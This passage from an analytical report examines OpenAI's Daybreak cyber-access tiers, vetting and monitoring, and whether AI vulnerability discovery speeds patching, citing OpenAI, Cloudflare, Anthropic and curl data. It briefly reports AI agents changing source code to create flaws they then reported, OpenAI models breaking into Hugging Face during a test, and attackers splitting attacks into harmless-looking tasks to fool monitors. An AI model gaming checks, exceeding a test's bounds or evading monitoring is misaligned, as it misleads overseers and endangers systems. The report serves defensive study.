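For this kind of work, approval for the lower tier makes almost no difference, because the model still refuses even without the screening. The test provides little evidence about everyday tasks such as reviewing code, where the lower tier may help much more. It also measures how often a model responds, not how often its exploits work.

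### Applying for access

Individuals, organizations and governments apply separately. OpenAI says an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, turn on extra account protection and register a physical security key before the identity check can begin. The company Persona handles this check, which includes a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The ID connects the account to a real person, and the key protects later logins.

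An organization applying for access may have to describe its security team, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Buying a subscription does not guarantee approval.

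In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets access. An ID check fits that description fairly well, but an applicant's value to the wider ecosystem does not, because someone has to judge whether, say, a browser maker contributes more than a clinic. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs that value against the other factors.

### What each tier unlocks

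Since August, TAC has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. The table shows the main rules as of late November 2026.

| | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, organizations, governments | Organizations and governments |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorized attacks on systems, research into new flaws |
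| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | With separate approval |

A Blue member who uses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same refusals as an ordinary user. The broad tier therefore gives defenders more freedom only with somewhat older models, and OpenAI reserves permissive use of its best models for a smaller group. This policy is much more cautious than OpenAI's April rhetoric about broad access.

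Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees or projects and the user then selects it for the request. This limits how many people in a large company can use the permissive settings.

### Promises, monitoring and withdrawal

Members must agree to use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product for customers. The April plan also required more trusted users to provide legal attestations, make basic security commitments and report abuse, according to TechInformed.

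Automated monitors check members' requests for suspicious activity. OpenAI may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, even for members in the Red tier. In August, the company urged members who use Codex, its programming agent, to turn on automatic review of risky actions. This protects against the agent as well as the user, which is sensible after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

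If OpenAI detects abuse, it can require a new login, cut the member's quota, move them to a lower tier or remove them. Individuals also lose approval if they switch off the extra account protection or remove their last qualifying security key. Correcting the settings does not restore access, so they have to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### A hospital and its contractor

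A hypothetical hospital has two IT employees and no security team. It pays a contractor to watch its network, and the contractor has 60 such clients.

The hospital could apply for Blue itself, and might qualify as a government body if a county runs it. But its two employees would still have to set up the model, check its findings and install the fixes on top of their usual work. For many hospitals, the contractor is the more realistic route.

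Ordinary Daybreak approval would not be enough for the contractor, because the rules forbid using it for customers. The contractor has to join OpenAI's partner program, which opened to more firms in August. A partner can build the models into a security product, or its own staff can operate them and give clients the results. The second arrangement suits a hospital that has nobody to run the model.

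Suppose OpenAI approves the contractor for Red. The contractor and the hospital agree in writing to test the website where patients book appointments, but not the machines on the wards. An analyst at the contractor turns on Daybreak and uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine the website's code. The model flags a flaw that lets one patient open another's records. The analyst confirms the flaw on a copy of the website, and the hospital installs the fix. Nobody at the hospital has used the model, because access stays with the partner (here, the contractor), as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains.

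This works because the contractor can read and change the website's code. If the flaw were in a ward monitor, the hospital would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

The hospital could also ask for subsidized access if it is a nonprofit or counts as critical infrastructure. But according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, expressing interest guarantees neither a subsidy nor access to a model. Another possible route is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings among thousands of American public bodies, including public hospitals. OpenAI began a pilot with it in September and chose public agencies and water systems for the first group, though hospitals might benefit later.

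### From a pilot to NATO

OpenAI has announced offers more often than it has published figures on who uses them. The table keeps the two apart.

| 2026 | What OpenAI offered | Known admissions or use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | A pilot and $10 million in credits | No count |
| 14 April | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | 17 companies named two days later |
| 29 April | Access for governments, large industry, small infrastructure operators and allies | No count |
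| 3 September | $1 billion in support over six months | 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces |
| 10 September | Blue for every verified US government body | No count for Daybreak |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of customers |
| 17 November | Details of work with NATO and European agencies | Up to 300 billion tokens a month at NATO |

The April expansion began smaller than the announcement suggested. A few hundred users were to get the model first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the 17 companies that had signed up by 16 April. Eight are large financial firms, such as Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and the others include Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco. The companies are much like Anthropic's partners, and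 JPMorgan Chase and Palo Alto Networks are in both groups. Baker's complaint about reserving such tools for "the biggest fanciest companies" would have applied to most of OpenAI's first list.

The April plan extended access to federal, state and local governments, companies whose products protect many other users, small infrastructure operators served by intermediaries, and allies.

Daybreak followed in May. In June, OpenAI announced a fuller version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, again as a limited release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. GPT-5.6-Cyber was released alongside the Blue and Red tiers in August.

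OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) gives the best count of members, "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces." OpenAI had therefore roughly met its April goal within five months. But one organization may have several workspaces, so the number of organizations could be well below 2,000. OpenAI also didn't say how many members were in the Red tier, so the count doesn't show how widely it had distributed its most permissive models.

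The same announcement included the $1 billion commitment, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit presumably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion, and a water utility cannot use it to replace an old control system or hire an engineer, although OpenAI also promised training and technical help. If recipients use all the credit within six months, they will average about $167 million a month.

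A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement covering federal, state, local and tribal governments, which employ about 23 million people. More than a million government employees already had ChatGPT through earlier agreements. Neither figure is a count of Daybreak users. Some towns entitled to use Blue may not have any staff who know how to use it.

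OpenAI gave far fewer people access to GPT-6 Cyber. It limited access at first because attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen their attacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason.

The clearest evidence of heavy use comes from NATO. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI wrote that the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens a month through its communications agency. "Up to" suggests a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which period the figure covered. Agents also read the same material many times, which raises the count. At 10 million tokens each, 100 agents examining one large program would use a billion tokens, so 300 billion would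 cover 300 such examinations. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws NATO staff fixed.

Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) describes an exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, where participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. OpenAI has also given access to the European Union's cyber agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. A Ukrainian ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

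### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A criminal who cannot pass the identity check may try to take over the account of someone who has passed it. Physical security keys are a strong defense against phishing, including the login relay used against Taiwanese researchers, because a key checks the website's address and doesn't respond to the wrong one.

The key does not help if the member is dishonest, lends it to a colleague or has malware on a logged-in computer. Organizations also have more freedom than individuals. In May, OpenAI let them simply attest that their own login systems resist phishing. Their programs can connect with an API key, a string of text that works much like a password and can leak. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires requests to come from an approved internet address, so a stolen API key alone would not be enough.

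OpenAI's verification process has gone wrong at least once. OpenAI told some individual Blue members that it had found a technical problem in the process, removed their access and invited them to reapply. It did not explain the problem or say how many accounts were affected, but the system had probably approved people without checking them properly. Asking them all to reapply was inconvenient for honest members but probably the safest response.

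### One contractor, many clients

A contractor with 60 clients needs only one approval, which makes vetting easier for OpenAI. But one stolen account could expose all 60 clients, especially if it contains reports of flaws they have not yet fixed.

If every account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, giving each of the 60 clients its own account would expose an average of 0.06 clients a year. The average is the same if they share one contractor's account, but a single theft would expose all 60. The contractor is the safer choice if it protects its account better than a typical hospital would, which seems likely, though thieves also have more reason to attack it.

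The contractor's remote management tools, which attackers already abuse, add to the danger. An intruder could use the AI model to find a flaw at the hospital and the remote tools to reach it.

OpenAI's main safeguards are to agree on the scope of each job, log the work and have people review the results. These safeguards depend heavily on the contractor. If OpenAI suspends the contractor for misuse, the hospital loses the service too, even though it did nothing wrong.

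### Researchers who are turned away

Some honest applicants cannot get access to Daybreak, which is not available in every region. An applicant who fails the identity check may not learn why, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision. Keeping the details of the check secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for a legitimate researcher to correct an error.

In August, OpenAI said both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception. An independent researcher who studies medical devices would therefore have to use Blue, even if their work requires writing exploits. This excludes some of the specialists Schneier and Lie most wanted to include.

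Approved members also run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged the problem with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the rise from 57.3 to 95.0 percent with its successor was a response to researchers' complaints. An unexpected refusal during an attack could delay a hospital's response.

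### Monitoring and confidentiality

OpenAI can look for misuse only in requests it can see. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, it does not keep some customers' requests or the model's answers. The hospital has good reason to want this, since the contractor might send a description of an unfixed flaw or records containing patients' names.

In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models for such customers. It was also concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who is using the model and why. TAC approval still does not include zero data retention, but customers can use it with GPT-6 Cyber if they set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. The name suggests checks that protect the customer's privacy, but a hospital would need to know what those checks record before it let its contractor send patient data.

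### Permission to attack a system

Verification can establish who a person is, but not who owns the server that person wants to test. An employee of a respectable security company could send the model the same request whether they were attacking a client's website with permission or a former employer's without it.

One of OpenAI's examples shows the difficulty. In August, it asked its models for a program that bypasses password protection on Apple computers and decrypts the login data stored by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. A security team might use such a program to test whether its monitoring would notice a theft, but the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report also wanted password-stealing software.

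Identity checks would have kept the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 from getting into the Red tier just by claiming to work for security firms. But if they took over an approved account, they could still fool a monitor with their other trick, splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks.

OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access would require more confidence about which systems members were targeting and whether they had permission. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help stop an agent from moving from the hospital's website into its ward machines, but it does much less against a member who lies about the scope.

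### Known misuse and outside audits

OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect to prevent all misuse. Its public descriptions of the program include no case of an approved member using a cyber model for an attack. This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI would usually discover such a case first and could decide whether to publish it.

No independent audit of TAC's vetting or monitoring appears to be public. The government tests of GPT-5.4-Cyber cannot show whether OpenAI admits the right people, because they test only the model. An auditor would need to know how many applicants OpenAI has refused, how many members it has removed for abuse, and how long those members had access before OpenAI noticed the abuse.

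## Whether wider access gives defenders time back

A strong model helps a vetted defender find flaws faster, but a flaw stays dangerous until the affected machines are running a fix. Most of the time goes into the work between finding the flaw and installing the fix, and much of that work still depends on people.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

After an organization finds a suspected flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and work out which team is responsible for the code. That team writes a fix and tests whether it works without breaking anything else. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. A company may only need to update its own servers, but the makers of a popular program depend on millions of users to update their copies.

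In the invented example below, the whole process takes 45 days. The third column shows what happens if AI makes finding flaws ten times faster, and the last column shows what happens if it makes every step except installation ten times faster.

| Step | Days without AI | Faster finding only | Everything faster except installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm it | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
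| Assign an owner | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Write a fix | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Test it | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Install it everywhere | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 36 | 18 |

Finding flaws ten times faster shortens the process by only a fifth. The other steps would take 35 days even if finding flaws took no time.

The table follows a single flaw, but a faster search usually also turns up more of them:

Weekly growth of the backlog = new findings per week − fixes per week

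A team that can fix ten flaws a week can keep up with eight new findings a week. If AI raises that number to 20, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 260 after half a year. A new finding at the back of the queue then waits 26 weeks. The team knows about flaws it would otherwise have missed, but a typical flaw now waits much longer to be fixed. The team can still fix the most dangerous flaws quickly if it rates their severity correctly.

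### OpenAI's security sprint

OpenAI has unrestricted access to its own models, so its internal security sprint shows what a defender can do with that access. OpenAI declared a "code red" and mobilized more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas. The sprint took priority over everything except critical business operations.

Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI had probably known about many of them already, because it was still collecting existing findings into a shared list. Assigning 250 people to the work may have helped as much that day as the models did.

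OpenAI then used AI agents to sort the findings, test them and write the fixes.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ownership | 90.6% | The chosen team agreed that the issue was its responsibility |
| Duplicates | 37% | The finding described an issue already on the list |
| Reproduced at runtime | 19.5% | Agents could trigger the flaw in a running copy of the software |
| False positives after the runtime check | 0.81% | The finding was wrong despite the check |
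| Rolled-back fixes | 0.53% | OpenAI undid the fix after applying it |

The findings outside the 19.5 percent were not necessarily false. To trigger a flaw, an agent needs a working copy of the service with the right settings. OpenAI began with a limited selection of services, and some tests failed because the copy was incomplete.

OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings or say exactly what each percentage was a share of. If there were 1,000 findings and 37 percent were duplicates, 630 would remain. If agents reproduced 19.5 percent of those, engineers would have about 123 well-supported findings, of which about one would be false, and 507 that still needed another kind of check.

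The low rollback rate is impressive because Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote all the patches. But engineers usually undo a patch when it breaks something people notice, so they have no reason to undo one that leaves the vulnerability open and breaks nothing.

OpenAI's follow-up checks also found that some fixes had been merged into the shared source code but not deployed to the machines that needed them. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other companies, lists treating a merged fix as finished work among the common bottlenecks. According to a chart note in the French version of OpenAI's sprint report, *Defense Factory*, marking an issue as completed does not prove that anyone independently verified the deployed fix. Some of the 53 issues closed on the first day may therefore have remained exploitable on some machines.

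OpenAI did not say how large the gap was or how long it took to go from a finding to a verified repair. That duration would be the best measure of whether the sprint saved time. In November, OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use its models to challenge its defenses. Whether they succeed should be a better test than the number of closed issues.

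### Companies that repair their own code

Cloudflare has published more detail about its repair process than OpenAI has. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model looks for flaws and another checks the results. Agents sometimes changed the source code to make an exploit work, then reported the flaw they had just created. Cloudflare now requires each exploit to work on the original code.

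By June 2026, the system had flagged 20,799 possible flaws, of which about 12,057 passed the first round of checks. Findings from another tool raised the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates, or 39 percent, close to OpenAI's 37 percent. It set aside 1,154 findings as low-risk or assigned to the wrong code, leaving 7,245 for its engineers. The post does not give the number they had fixed.

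Cloudflare also said that for a typical program of about 30,000 lines, the system takes about 14 hours to find and check the flaws and propose fixes for 80 of them. People then review the changes. Fixes for the ten or so most serious flaws reach Cloudflare's live systems within five days, and the rest follow over 15 to 20 days, because installing 80 changes at once could break things. If AI reduced the 14 hours to zero, the urgent fixes would arrive only about half a day earlier.

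Other companies that control their own code have made quick progress. According to OpenAI's playbook, the financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla can also get fixes to users unusually easily because Firefox normally updates itself.

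Defenders do not always need a frontier model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said patching went faster than in its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Broad access to such models can evidently save time for organizations whose engineers are free to act on the results.

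### Flaws found and fixed in open-source software

The growing backlog is clearest in open-source projects. Anthropic uses its models to scan them and reports flaws to their maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers. The table compares Anthropic's results for May and November. Some of the May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

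| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new ones.

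That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers need time to respond to recent reports, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Still, the dashboard lists a flaw as "patched" once a fix exists, and many users may not have installed it.

Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings and says this human review limits how quickly it can report them. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 findings through this route. Even when nobody attacks, delay can make a report redundant. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 18 cases in which maintainers had already patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

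Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questioned Anthropic's records. In September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. A team that trusts inflated ratings can't tell which flaws in its backlog to fix first.

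In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders have little to check until the flaws are fixed.

OpenAI has worked with fewer projects than Anthropic but has had more patches accepted per project. Patch the Planet, its program with the security company Trail of Bits, covers 65 projects. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program has identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. That is about seven accepted patches per project, compared with fewer than one released patch for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws. Patches are accepted before they are released, so OpenAI's measure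 is somewhat easier to meet, but the difference is still large. The most likely explanation is the amount of human help. OpenAI wrote that Trail of Bits had engineers working full-time on the first 19 projects, looking for flaws, filtering out false alarms and writing patches.

### What maintainers say about the volume

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, the heavily audited transfer program that Mythos Preview also scanned. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were also much better than before, which made the work harder in one respect, because maintainers can quickly reject nonsense but have to investigate a detailed, plausible report. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had become worried.

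Giving curl's team more AI would not solve this problem. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, listed four AI tools the team already used, including OpenAI's Codex Security. Many other people were also running AI on curl's code. Each newly approved researcher may send more reports, while the number of people who can assess those reports stays about the same. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90 percent of the code added in a year.

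The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had. The pause gave the maintainers time to rest and return to improvements they had neglected, but any flaws that people would have reported in July were still in the code.

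The reports have also made curl safer. For a release on 14 October, Stenberg's team prepared fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, up from nine in the previous release. The team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of the vulnerabilities was so serious. Without the reports, attackers with strong open-weight models might have found some of these flaws first.

Maintainers and AI companies disagree more about who should do the extra work than about whether to report flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic responded by supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort through reports. OpenAI promised that a human security engineer would review every Patch the Planet finding before a maintainer saw it.

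In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) asks only that reports be accurate and easy to handle, whether a person or an AI found the flaw. His project now takes reports in its public issue tracker, and he has invited others to help assess them. More people can help this way, but attackers can also read about a flaw before there is a fix.

### Detecting and containing an intruder

Patching does not remove an intruder already inside or stop one who logs in with a stolen password, so defenders also need to detect intrusions and limit the damage.

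AI can directly save defenders time by assessing alerts. Brockman wrote that models at OpenAI assess almost all security alerts before a person sees them. The hypothetical team from the breakout example needs 25 minutes to respond and spends 12 of them assessing the alert. If a model cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the team's margin against the average breakout time in 2025 rises from 4 minutes to 14.

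Those ten minutes are useful only if the model is right. If it labels a real attack harmless, the intruder may stay for weeks. Brockman gave no error rate for OpenAI's system. He advised other organizations to start by testing a model on old alerts with known outcomes, and to leave every decision to a person at first. OpenAI is connecting more alerts to automatic responses but keeps people in charge of the decisions with the greatest impact.

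AI can also detect fraud that no software patch would prevent. At a bank with access to Mythos Preview, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, according to Anthropic. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Older security methods still work against AI agents. After the Hugging Face incident, a speaker quoted by Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that an agent can do only what its stolen account allows and reach only the machines its network connection allows. If a hospital puts its patient records on a separate part of the network and gives each employee access only to what they need, an intruder who takes over a receptionist's account has much less to steal, however fast the AI works.

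Website owners can also put a rule in front of a vulnerable application to block requests that look like a known attack. This gives them time to install a proper fix. Cloudflare sells a service that proposes such rules together with patches. The rule is only a temporary measure, because an attacker may find a request that it does not block.

### Who gains least

Small operators with old systems and no security staff are likely to save the least time. If a water utility has to wait for a manufacturer's update and a planned shutdown before it can repair its pump controllers, installation might take 180 days instead of 15, and the 45-day process from the first example would become 210 days. Finding the flaw ten times faster would reduce that to 201 days, a saving of about 4 percent. If the manufacturer no longer supports the controllers, it may never release a fix.

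Large organizations can have the same problem when they don't control the software. Stenberg described a meeting with a huge American power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. A vulnerability scanner had found the file, but the company still had to work out which application had installed it, and a small utility might have nobody to do that.

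Wider access for others could even leave such operators worse off. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. If a utility's only technician can test five updates a month and suppliers start sending 25, the technician falls another 20 behind every month. The suppliers are right to publish the fixes, but each fix also alerts attackers to a flaw that stays open until the technician installs it.

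After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help and access to its models. It said teams had used this support to patch flaws and confirm the repairs while water service continued. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

OpenAI also held a meeting of utility companies that together serve more than half the US population. That share suggests that large utilities were well represented, but the smallest may not have had anyone to send.
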